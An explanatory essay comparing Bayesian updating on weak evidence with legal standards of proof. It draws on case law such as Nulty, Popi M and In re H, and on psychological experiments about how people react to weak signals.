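# Weak Evidence: Bayesian Updating Compared with Legal Standards of Proof

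## Degrees of belief and standards of proof

Bayesian updating and legal standards of proof are two ways of drawing conclusions from evidence. A Bayesian reasoner gives a claim a probability and revises it whenever new evidence arrives. A court hears the evidence its rules allow, compares all of it with a fixed standard, and finds the claim proved or not proved. The two procedures differ most over weak evidence, which makes a claim somewhat more or less likely without settling it. A Bayesian always adjusts the probability a little in response to such evidence, while a court may return the same verdict it would have returned without it.

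Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, uses an example in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007) to distinguish reasonable belief from legal proof. He imagines a police commissioner who tells a friend, in strict confidence, that Wulky Wilkinsen is the city's crime kingpin. The friend would be foolhardy to insult Wilkinsen after that, but no court would imprison Wilkinsen on the commissioner's word.

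The friend should believe that Wilkinsen is far more likely than a man picked at random to be a crime boss. How the friend should act depends on both that probability and the consequences of a mistake. Politeness takes little effort and gangsters are dangerous, so being polite is wise even if the probability is modest. A court, however, may not make any finding on this evidence.

Yudkowsky distinguishes rational evidence, legal evidence and scientific knowledge. Rational evidence is the widest category. *Rational Evidence*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, defines it as any observation that is more likely or less likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Legal evidence is the rational evidence that a court agrees to consider. Scientific knowledge, for Yudkowsky, consists of generalisations that anyone can test by running a new experiment, without trusting an authority.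 For example, he writes that he is wearing white socks, and a reader has good reason to believe him. He could testify to this in court, but a reader could testify only that he had said so. The claim is not scientific knowledge, because nobody else can test it by repeating that evening.

Yudkowsky thinks societies deliberately chose the narrower categories because they want a pool of especially reliable findings. In a reply to a commenter, he adds that people may set the standards for science as they see fit, but the mathematics of probability still constrains them.

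### What the Bayesian does

Wilkinsen either runs the city's crime or he does not, so it is unclear what it means to say that he probably does. Some judges have thought that it means very little, at least when expressed as a number. In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (Toulson, 2013), the English Court of Appeal considered the cause of a fire at a recycling centre. The trial judge had blamed a cigarette end that an electrician dropped, while the electrician's insurer blamed a live cable. Counsel for the council argued that where several causes are possible, a court should give each one a probability and see whether any exceeds 50%. Lord Justice Toulson called this "intrinsically unsound". He held that one can put a percentage on a future event, but not on whether something has happened, because "Either it has or it has not."

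In the lecture *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Leggatt (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses an example to argue that we can assign probabilities to past events. Someone tosses two coins and hides them after they land. Anybody asked for the probability that both show heads will answer 25%.

Leggatt, borrowing from the philosopher Hugh Mellor, explains the disagreement by distinguishing kinds of probability. A chance is a feature of the physical world, such as the risk of catching a disease after exposure. Toulson had chances in mind, and these do cease to apply once the event is over. A credence measures how strongly a person believes something, whether about the past or the future. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring credences by bets: a person willing to stake £4 for a total return of £10 if a team wins the league has a credence of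 at least 40% that it will. Leggatt also describes epistemic probability, the degree of belief that a given body of evidence justifies. He argues that courts should care about this kind, because litigants are owed more than a report of how confident the judge feels.

Legal probabilists are scholars who hold that probability theory can explain or improve how courts weigh evidence. Most of them treat the probabilities of disputed facts as evidence-based degrees of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). A degree of belief, which philosophers also call a "credence", is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1.

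Toulson also thought percentages for past events "illusory", and Leggatt largely agrees with him on this point, because without supporting statistics, a statement that an oxygen tap was 55% likely to have been off looks scientific but is mostly a subjective impression. Legal probabilists reply that a rough figure or a range is often enough, and that common sense and experience can supply it. That reply seems fair as long as nobody mistakes the figure for a measurement.

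The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before a person takes an item of evidence into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the force of the item itself. It is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayesian updating is then one multiplication:

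posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Leggatt's coins can be used to check the method. The claim is that both landed heads. Before anyone looks, its probability is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Then somebody uncovers the first coin and it shows heads. If the claim is true, this was certain to happen. If the claim is false, three equally likely results remain (heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), and the first coin shows heads in only one of them, so the probability was 1/3. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/3, or 3. Multiplying odds of 1 to 3 by 3 gives 1 to 1, or 50%. This is correct because the claim now depends only on whether the other coin landed heads, which has a probability of 50%.

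A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Evidence is weak when its ratio is close to 1, say between about 1/10 and 10.

The commissioner's remark is strong evidence in this sense, because he is vastly more likely to name Wilkinsen if Wilkinsen is the kingpin than if he is not. But strong evidence need not make a claim probable. Suppose that the friend's prior was one in a hundred thousand, as it might be for any resident of a large city, and that the remark raises it to one in fifty. The odds have gone up about two thousandfold, but Wilkinsen is still very probably not the kingpin, even though it would be stupid to insult him.

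### What the court does

A court first decides whether an item of evidence is admissible, meaning whether it may consider the item at all. At this stage the law is close to Bayesian updating. Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives with amendments to December 2024), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. The drafters' notes, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), show that they meant the bar to be low. The notes quote a treatise, "A brick is not a wall," and add that the language of probability helps to separate whether a court should hear an item from whether the evidence as a whole is enough.

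The legal scholar Richard Lempert expressed relevance as a likelihood ratio in 1977, with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* sets out. The culprit left type A blood at the scene, the accused has type A blood, and so does half the suspect population. The blood at the scene was certain to be type A if the accused is guilty and had a probability of one half of being type A if he is innocent, so the ratio is 2. Someone who had put the probability of his guilt at 20% should raise it to 33%. The match doesn't prove guilt on its own, but it is plainly relevant. On Lempert's reading, only evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 is irrelevant.

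Ronald Allen, a critic of the probabilistic approach, disputes that reading with the example of a murder in a small town. A witness saw the accused driving there beforehand. The prosecution says he was on his way to kill, and the defence says he was going to see his mother. The drive is equally likely on either account, so the likelihood ratio is 1, yet any judge would admit the evidence.

Probabilists reply that Allen has compared too few possibilities. The accused could also be innocent because he was never in the town, and the sighting is strong evidence against that. If the comparison includes every way of being innocent, the ratio is well above 1. The reply works for this case, but the ratio depends on which alternatives one compares, and a judge may not know all of them until late in the trial. Other critics doubt that the drafters had mathematical probability in mind. It is safest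 to call the legal idea of relevance close to the Bayesian one.

A Bayesian has to count every item whose likelihood ratio differs from 1, whereas a court can refuse to hear evidence that it agrees is relevant. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude an item if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules shut out whole classes of evidence. The best known covers hearsay, a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. If the friend testified to the commissioner's remark to prove that Wilkinsen is the kingpin, that would be hearsay.

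The commissioner could testify himself, but only within limits. A witness who is not testifying as an expert may give an opinion only if it rests on what he perceived, so the commissioner could describe what he saw Wilkinsen do on a particular night but could not tell the court who runs the city's crime. His officers' written reports would not easily be admitted either, because the hearsay exception for public records leaves out, in criminal cases, what police personnel observed. Courts do admit plenty of hearsay under other exceptions, including business records and things people blurt out in shock, but the commissioner's private word fits none of them. The reasons for excluding it have more to do with the power of officials than with whether this one is telling the truth.

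The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial it lies on the prosecution, and in a civil suit it generally lies on the party that needs the fact to win. Leggatt thinks that the burden is really for cases in which the evidence is too poor to support a finding either way, and that exact ties in probability, which it would also settle, almost never occur.

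His main example is the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm Mediterranean weather when water burst into her engine room. The owners, who were claiming on their insurance, suggested a collision with a submarine, and the insurers suggested worn-out plating. The trial judge effectively ruled out the insurers' account of how the plating failed and chose the submarine as the best remaining explanation, though he thought it extremely improbable. The House of Lords reversed him in 1985 because he had overlooked a third option, which was to hold that the owners had not proved their case. A court that finds a claim "not proved" therefore need not believe that the claim is false.

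The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. In an ordinary civil dispute, the claim must be more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in America, the preponderance of the evidence, and Toulson states that the two phrases mean the same. Criminal trials use the strictest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. American law also has a middle standard, clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court explained all three in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which a mother had petitioned to have her son committed indefinitely to a mental hospital. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a standard serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". Two private parties arguing over money should share that risk about equally, while in a criminal case society takes nearly all of it. The Court held that the loss of liberty from commitment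 was too serious for the ordinary civil standard and that psychiatric diagnosis was too uncertain for the criminal one, so it required clear and convincing evidence.

Scholars have attached numbers to standards of proof, such as 95% for the criminal standard, but courts mostly decline to. One US appeals court said in 1988 that attempts to define reasonable doubt only "muddy the water".

The trials of O.J. Simpson, the former American football star, applied different standards of proof to the same killings. Someone stabbed his ex-wife Nicole Brown Simpson and her friend Ronald Goldman to death in Los Angeles in June 1994. A criminal jury acquitted him of both murders in 1995. The victims' families sued, and in 1997 a civil jury found that he had killed them. The California Court of Appeal upheld that verdict in *Rufo v. Simpson* (2001), and the California Supreme Court then let the $33.5 million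 judgment stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Upholds $33.5-Million Verdict Against O.J. Simpson*.

The Simpson civil case also involved the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, although people usually describe the story as one about two standards. Of the total damages, $25 million was punitive. Under California Civil Code section 3294, a plaintiff can recover punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. The legislature introduced that requirement in 1987, as the court noted in *Mattco Forge Inc v Arthur Young and Co*. The jury found that Simpson had acted with oppression and malice.

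The two verdicts do not contradict each other. The acquittal meant that the prosecution had not met the criminal standard, and a single degree of belief, high but not high enough to convict, would fit both verdicts. But the standards may not be the only reason the verdicts differed. The trials had different juries, and Simpson testified only at the second.

### Who holds which view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces legal probabilism to the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, whose book on probability came out in 1713. The modern debate began in the United States. John Kaplan used decision theory in 1968 to analyse when a jury should convict, and in 1970 Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley gave one of the first systematic accounts of how Bayes' theorem could help a court weigh evidence. Laurence Tribe's 1971 reply, "Trial by Mathematics", warned that jurors impressed by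 formulas would lose sight of the human side of their task. Legal probabilism gained ground later in the century alongside the economic analysis of law, but its supporters remain a minority among legal scholars. Some opponents hold that a court should accept whichever account best explains the evidence, and others that a verdict requires knowledge, which no probability short of certainty guarantees.

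As a norm for private belief, Bayesian updating has a more committed following among the rationalists, a loose community of writers who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays and the online forum LessWrong. Their position does not require legal probabilism. Yudkowsky wants the friend to update on the commissioner's remark but is content for the court to ignore it. Leggatt accepts that a judge deciding what happened is assessing probabilities, but would still prefer judges to leave percentages out of their judgments.

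## How weak evidence moves a probability

Most of what people learn about a disputed claim changes its odds only slightly. Suppose stock is going missing from a warehouse and the claim is that a particular employee is stealing it. Before anyone looks into him, the probability is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Then ten small facts emerge, such as that he has bought a new car, keeps volunteering for the night shift, and gave a vague answer about a missing pallet. Each fact is 1.5 times as probable if he is the thief as if he is not, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

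Suppose too that the facts are independent, meaning that whether or not he is the thief, learning one fact doesn't help in guessing the others. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so each new fact raises the odds by a factor of 1.5. Real facts about one person often aren't independent in this way, and the calculation below can then badly overstate the case.

| Facts so far | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that he is the thief |
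|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.1% |
| 9 | 38 | 28% |
| 10 | 58 | 37% |
| 12 | 130 | 57% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 97% |

The first fact raises the probability by half a percentage point and the tenth raises it by almost nine, although the two are equally strong. Each fact multiplies the odds by 1.5, which adds little while the odds are small. A manager who judged each fact by its effect on a 1% suspicion would discard all ten and stay at 1%, when the probability should be 37%.

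The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who attacked probabilistic accounts of legal proof in his 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*, thought that multiplying likelihood ratios gives too little credit to corroboration. He argued that confidence should jump when independent witnesses agree on something unlikely. Multiplication does produce a jump. Two independent witnesses with a likelihood ratio of 10 each raise the probability of a claim from 1% to about 9% and then to about 50%. How large the jump should be is still an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

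### Adding in decibans

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes long calculations easier to follow. Alan Turing and his statistical assistant I. J. Good used them at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War to judge whether many weak clues together made a guess about a German cipher setting likely enough to be worth pursuing. Turing's unit was the ban, which represents a factor of ten in the odds. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so the number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds or of the likelihood ratio.

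Even odds are 0 decibans. A 1% probability is about −20, and a 99% probability is about +20. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is worth 1.76 decibans wherever the probability happens to stand. The warehouse sum becomes:

−19.96 + (10 × 1.76) = −2.35 decibans

That is odds of 0.58 to 1, or 37% again. A fact that is one and a half times as probable if the man is innocent subtracts 1.76 decibans, which cancels one of the ten facts against him. The order of the facts makes no difference.

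Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". The term has since acquired conflicting meanings, so Lazic (2026) avoids it in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*. Good also thought that one deciban was about the smallest change in evidence a person can feel, which would make each warehouse fact only just noticeable.

Forensic scientists often put likelihood ratios into words. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) includes a scale adapted from the guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. The version here adds decibans and the effect each band would have on a claim that started at a probability of 1%.

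| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Wording | A 1% claim moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | −3 to 3 | no support for either hypothesis | 0.5% to 2% |
| 2 to 10 | 3 to 10 | weak support | 2% to 9% |
| 10 to 100 | 10 to 20 | moderate support | 9% to 50% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 20 to 30 | moderately strong support | 50% to 91% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 30 to 40 | strong support | 91% to 99% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 40 to 60 | very strong support | 99% to 99.99% |
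| over 1,000,000 | over 60 | extremely strong support | over 99.99% |

Morrison and colleagues point out that the cut-offs are arbitrary and that other scales use different words and ranges. Under the lowest band, an expert who reported on the ten warehouse facts one at a time would write "no support" ten times, even though the ten together have a ratio of 58, which counts as "moderate support". The band is reasonable for a single judgement made by feel, since nobody can reliably tell a ratio of 1.3 from one of 0.8, but it misleads anyone who combines the verbal ratings instead of the ratios.

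### Strong evidence, probable claims

Strong evidence can leave a claim improbable, as the police commissioner's remark did in the previous section. A claim can also be very probable even though a new piece of evidence for it is weak. For example, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a claim's probability from 90% to only 93%.

Cohen raised an objection that philosophers call the problem of completeness. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so if the evidence leaves a claim with a low probability, it leaves the denial with a high one. Weak evidence for something then seems to become strong evidence against it. For example, a rumour that the defendant spent the night of the crime in a bar is weak evidence that he was there. Calling the rumour strong evidence that he was somewhere else would be absurd, but Cohen thought probability theory committed its users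 to doing so.

Legal probabilists reply that the objection uses the posterior probability to measure the strength of the evidence, when it should use the likelihood ratio. If the probability that he was in the bar was 5% before the rumour, and the rumour is 1.5 times as likely to circulate if he was there, that probability rises to 7%. The probability that he was elsewhere falls from 95% to 93%, and it remains high almost entirely because of the prior. The rumour has a likelihood ratio of 1/1.5, or 0.67, for the claim that he was elsewhere, so it is weak evidence against that claim.

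This seems to me a complete answer to the charge that probability manufactures evidence out of ignorance.

 

A probability of 50% can reflect either plentiful evidence that happens to balance or almost no evidence at all, and the number alone doesn't show which. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a rival to Bayesian theory in which a claim and its denial can both have little support.

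A piece of evidence can also look strong because people have heard only half of its likelihood ratio. When Barry George was tried for murdering the British television presenter Jill Dando, the key evidence was a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, jurors heard that such a particle was very unlikely to be there if he had not fired the gun, but not how likely it was if he had. An expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, which makes the ratio 1 and the particle worthless as evidence, and George won his appeal in 2007. A later study of the transcript argued that the expert had not compared a consistent pair of hypotheses, so the ratio of 1 is also doubtful.

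### "No evidence"

Almost every claim that people bother to dispute has some evidence in its favour, in the broad sense of "evidence" that Bayesians use. Saying that there is "no evidence" for such a claim is therefore usually false if taken literally and ambiguous if taken loosely.

A newspaper might report that there is no evidence that Wulky Wilkinsen, the supposed kingpin of the previous section, runs the city's crime. This could mean that the police have never investigated him, which gives readers no reason to change their minds. It could mean that detectives spent five years investigating him and found nothing, which is a reason to think him innocent. Or it could mean that the police have a good deal of material that no court would admit, which would make readers more suspicious if they knew about it. The reporter could avoid this ambiguity by writing what investigators had looked for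 and what they had found.

Lawyers can make a similar mistake with numbers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the defendant's blood matches a stain, and 5% of people would match by chance. His lawyer argues that about 500 people in a town of 10,000 would match, so the defendant has a 1 in 500 chance of being the source and the match is worthless. But the match raised his chance about twentyfold, from 1 in 10,000. If other evidence had already narrowed the suspects to a hundred people, the match would raise his chance from 1% to about 17%.

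When a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose the police search Wilkinsen's house for account books, which they are certain not to find if he is innocent. If they had a 95% chance of finding them were he guilty, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 5% divided by 100%, or 1/20, which is fairly strong evidence of innocence. If they had only a 30% chance, the ratio is 0.7, which is very weak evidence. Ten independent searches of this weaker kind would still have a combined ratio of about 1/35. The proverb that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly true only when the search had no chance of finding anything.

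### Why expected evidence must balance

The same point holds for any observation that someone might make. If seeing it would raise the probability of a claim, failing to see it must lower that probability. Yudkowsky calls this rule conservation of expected evidence, and it follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

probability now = (chance of seeing it × probability if seen) + (chance of not seeing it × probability if not seen)

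The current probability is a weighted average of the two values it could take once the evidence is known, so if one of those values is higher than the current probability, the other must be lower.

In a worked case in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a suspect's blood type matches a stain at a murder scene, which raises the probability of his guilt from 1% to 13.8%. A witness who was nearby has a 70% chance of reporting that she saw him if he is the murderer and a 40% chance if he is not. If she reports seeing him, the likelihood ratio is 1.75 and the probability rises to 21.9%. If she reports that she did not, the ratio is 0.5 and the probability falls to 7.4%. The chance that she will report seeing him is 44%, and weighting 21.9% by 0.44 and 7.4% by 0.56 gives 13.8%, the probability before she spoke. The detective can therefore expect her report to change the probability of guilt, but not to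 raise it on average.

If an event would raise the probability of a claim, its absence must lower it. People break this rule when they count both outcomes as support. In 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. He would surely have treated an act of sabotage as evidence of a plot, so the lack of sabotage had to be evidence against one, though perhaps only weak evidence if plotters would have been likely to wait.

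Upward and downward changes in a probability can balance on average without being equally likely. Someone estimating the probability that a volcano will erupt before the end of the year should lower the estimate slightly after each quiet week, possibly until December. This steady decline isn't a sign of bias, because each week also carried a small chance of an eruption, which would have raised the estimate to 100%.

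### What people do with weak signals

Psychologists have compared people's probability judgments with Bayes' rule since the 1960s, often using bags of poker chips. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards published a well-known set of these experiments in 1966. The standard design uses two bags, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it, and asks the participant for the probability that it is the mostly red bag. Since the experimenter knows the mixtures, every question has an exact right answer.

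In a 1968 example from Edwards, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Twelve draws from one of the bags produce eight red chips and four blue. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favor of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip cancels a red one. The four remaining red chips turn even starting odds into odds of about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People typically answered between 70% and 80%. A single red chip would justify 70%, so those who answered 70% had in effect counted only one of the four.

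For decades, researchers took this sluggishness to be the main human error. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that earlier experiments had not tested very weak evidence. A 2019 survey covered some 500 experimental treatments, and in those that showed participants a single draw, the mixture was never closer to even than 60 to 40, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

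They ran the missing test online with 500 people. A computer chose one of two decks with equal probability and showed the participant one card from it, and the participant stated the chance that the card came from each deck. The decks held different numbers of diamonds and spades, which gave 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02 to 20. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so participants could not easily read off the answer.

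Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but with the weakest cards they moved as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was, and with strong cards they moved too little. An earlier version of the study, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), puts the switch from overreaction to underreaction at a 64% mixture, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. When the decks were identical, so that the card carried no information, 96% of participants correctly stayed at 50%.

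Augenblick and colleagues explain the errors by suggesting that people can usually tell which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how much it matters, so they tend to react moderately. The errors were larger among people who scored worse on a test of careful reasoning, and they shrank with practice. On the curve fitted in the earlier version, people treat a ratio of 1.5 as about 1.6 and a ratio of 20 as about 8.

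That version also reports that participants who saw several cards reacted too little to how many there were, and that those who could buy cards bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. If this carries over to the warehouse, the manager will judge each fact about right but combine them badly, and end up well short of 37%.

Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans how a basket changes a team's chance of winning. A basket early in the game changes that chance little, while one near the end can change it a lot. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth.

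Markets were harder to test because nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. The team used a consequence of the balancing rule, that a Bayesian's uncertainty must fall, on average, by as much as their beliefs move. Leggatt's two hidden coins from the previous section illustrate this. The probability of two heads starts at 25%. Uncovering one coin takes it to 50% or 0%, a squared change of 0.0625 either way. Uncertainty, measured as the probability times one minus itself, falls by the same amount, from 0.1875 to an average of 0.125. If prices regularly move more than uncertainty falls, traders are overreacting.

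The researchers applied this test to over 5 million transactions on a sports betting market and to about 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much while the outcome was far off and the news was weak. In the options market, the pattern reversed in the last two weeks before expiry. The test uses the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and prices also reflect attitudes to risk, but the results agree well with the card experiments.

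Newer studies show limits to this pattern. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people neglect several features of a problem at once, which can make them overreact to strong signals as well as weak ones. Their experiments support this model. Reactions also depend on the task. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when inferring the hidden state of affairs but overreacted when forecasting what would happen next.

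### When weak support lowers belief

In some experiments, weak evidence for a claim has made people believe it less. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, reported this "weak evidence effect" in 2011 after five experiments (Brown University, 2011). In one, participants read that hybrid and electric cars could cut carbon emissions and estimated the chance that such cars would make up a fifth of the American fleet by 2025. Some also read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buyers. Those participants gave lower estimates, even though other people who saw the tax credit by itself rated it as favourable evidence.

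The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Before the 2010 midterm elections, participants could take a certain $10 or gamble on winning $30 if the Republicans regained the House of Representatives. Those who had learned that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close race were less willing to gamble than those who had not. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) names the newspaper as the Denver Post. After learning that a fridge had lost power for 30 minutes, people were also less willing to bet that the milk in it would spoil.

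Fernbach and Sloman think that people given one cause focus on it and forget the others. If the tax credit hadn't been mentioned, people would have thought of petrol prices or better batteries, which are more persuasive.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) offers another explanation, in which the reaction is partly rational because listeners consider that somebody chose what to share. They expect an advocate to lead with the best argument, so they take a weak one as a sign that nothing better exists. Suppose an advocate has a strong argument available 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and always uses it when available. A listener who hears only a weak argument can then infer that the strong one is missing, which has a likelihood ratio of 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5. If the weak argument has a likelihood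 ratio of 1.5 by itself, the combined ratio is 0.75, and belief should fall.

The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her co-authors explain the effect of faint praise in a similar way, using examples such as a job reference that mentions only punctuality and politeness. Their version of Bayes' theorem accounts for what the reader would have expected the reference to include, and it fitted their experimental data well. This explanation works best when people believe an advocate picked the evidence. It is less convincing for the fridge example, unless participants assumed the experimenters had told them the most important fact.

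This matters in court because forensic experts use phrases such as "weak support" in their reports. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave 494 people, and then another 411, a summary of a theft trial with expert testimony of varying strength, expressed in words or numbers. Participants who read evidence weakly supporting guilt tended to become less sure of the accused's guilt, mostly when the expert used words. Weak evidence of innocence did not have a similar reverse effect. Martire and colleagues think the results fit an expectation-based account, in which jurors count it against the prosecution when its evidence is weaker than they expected.

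A 2014 follow-up by some of the same researchers, with 404 participants and a burglary trial, compared ways of presenting weak evidence. Morrison and colleagues report that 64% of people moved in the wrong direction when the expert used only words, 32% when they also saw the whole verbal scale, and 13% when the expert gave a number. Some of the 13% may have been online participants who were not paying attention. These results suggest that an expert whose result has a likelihood ratio of 5 would do better to give the number.

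Across the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, people usually changed their probabilities far less than Bayes' rule requires, and a presented likelihood ratio of 1 million often had the effect of a ratio below 10. Explaining likelihood ratios hardly helped. In one experiment, excluding people who started at even odds, 7 of the 232 people who received an explanation updated by the stated ratio, compared with 2 of the 272 who received none.

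Some of this caution is sensible. If a laboratory mixes up samples once in a thousand tests, no match it reports can have a likelihood ratio much above a thousand, whatever the expert calculates. Participants also gave the same stated ratio more weight for DNA than for shoe prints, which suggests that they considered the method as well as the number. Several studies asked about guilt, although the ratio concerned only who had left the trace. But doubts about the laboratory cannot explain why people would lower their belief in guilt after hearing evidence for it.

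### Forecasters who take small steps

People who practise on real questions may be the best at updating on weak evidence. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) analysed a four-year tournament in which volunteers made over 400,000 probability forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions and could revise them as news came in. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while weaker ones either made rare, large revisions or kept restating their first answer. Frequent updaters also tended to know more about the subject, be more open-minded and look at more information.

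Most daily news about a distant event has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should move a probability by only a percentage point or two. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky similarly advises shifting a belief down a little when a small piece of evidence goes against it, then waiting for more.

The tournament data alone cannot show that small steps cause accuracy, because knowledge may lead people both to update in small steps and to forecast accurately. An experiment within the tournament gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers report in Scientific American that they gave one hour of training to about half of the forecasters, chosen at random. The trained group then updated in smaller, more frequent steps and forecast more accurately than the control group, though the training may also have improved their accuracy in other ways.

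## Weighing facts one at a time or all together

A forecaster who thinks a past event 40% likely can use that 40% in every later estimate, but an English judge usually cannot. Lord Hoffmann explained the position in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. If a legal rule requires a party to prove a fact, the judge has to decide whether it happened, and "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." Hoffmann called this a "binary system" whose only values are 0 and 1. If the party with the burden of proof proves the fact, it gets a 1 and the court treats it as certain. If the judge is left in doubt, that party has not proved the fact, so it gets a 0 and the court treats it as not having happened.

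The rule does little harm when the disputed fact settles the case by itself. If two drivers disagree about who ran a red light, one of them has to win, and choosing the likelier account produces the fewest wrong verdicts. The rule causes problems when the fact is only a step towards answering another question, especially one about the future.

Suppose a judge has to estimate the risk that a man will harm a child. If the man harmed another child in the past, the risk is 50%. If he did not, it is practically zero. The judge isn't sure whether he did.

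| Probability that he harmed the other child | Risk, using that probability | Risk under the binary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 49% | 24.5% | 0% |
| 51% | 25.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 50% |

The binary rule understates the risk below the halfway mark and overstates it above. Near that mark, a tiny change in the judge's opinion moves the assessed risk from zero to 50%.

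### A "real possibility" of abuse

The best-known English case on the problem is *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996), which the House of Lords decided in December 1995. A mother had four daughters and lived with the father of the younger two, whom the judges call Mr R. In 1993 the eldest girl, then 15, told the police that Mr R had sexually abused her since she was seven or eight. A jury acquitted him of rape after 14 minutes. Nottinghamshire County Council still asked a civil court to place the three younger girls, aged 13, 8 and 2, in care, relying only on the alleged abuse of their sister.

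Under section 31 of the Children Act 1989, a court may make a care order only if it is satisfied that the child "is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm". Nobody suggested that the younger girls had already been harmed, so the council had to show that they were likely to be. After hearing evidence for seven days, Judge Davidson found that the mother and Mr R had both lied to him. But he could not be sure "to the requisite high standard of proof" that the eldest girl's account was true, so he thought he could not make a care order. He added that he was "more than a little suspicious" of Mr R and that, had it been relevant, he would have found a "real possibility" that the girl was telling the truth.

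The council lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two, although all five judges accepted much of its argument. They agreed that the council had to prove past abuse only on the balance of probabilities, and that "likely" harm need not be more likely than not. Lord Nicholls, who wrote for the majority, gave the example of a walker who asks whether it is likely to rain on Kinder Scout, a hill in Derbyshire, and wants to know whether there is a real risk of rain. In the same way, harm to a child is "likely" if there is a real possibility of it that nobody could sensibly ignore, given how grave the harm would be.

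The judges split over what a court may use to reach that conclusion. Nicholls held that a prediction must start from facts that the parties admit or that one of them has proved. He pointed out that the same Act lets authorities investigate and courts make interim orders on reasonable suspicion or belief, but requires a court to be "satisfied" before it makes a final order. He also thought it would be odd if evidence too weak to show that a child was suffering harm could show, on the same allegation, that the child was likely to suffer it. His main concern was that if an allegation counted whenever a judge could not dismiss it, the accused parent would have to disprove it or risk losing the child.

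That last argument is strong against a rule under which any allegation that survives the trial is enough, but weaker against a judge who weighs the allegation by its probability. In the table above, a 10% suspicion produces a 5% risk, which a court could reasonably consider too low to justify removing a child. But judges don't have such tables, and "real possibility" is a loose phrase, as Judge Davidson's own finding shows. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought the judge had tested the girl's account against too strict a standard. If Lord Lloyd was right, the judge may have believed that she was probably telling the truth, and the court still counted her allegation as 0. The majority were satisfied that the judge had in substance applied the ordinary standard.

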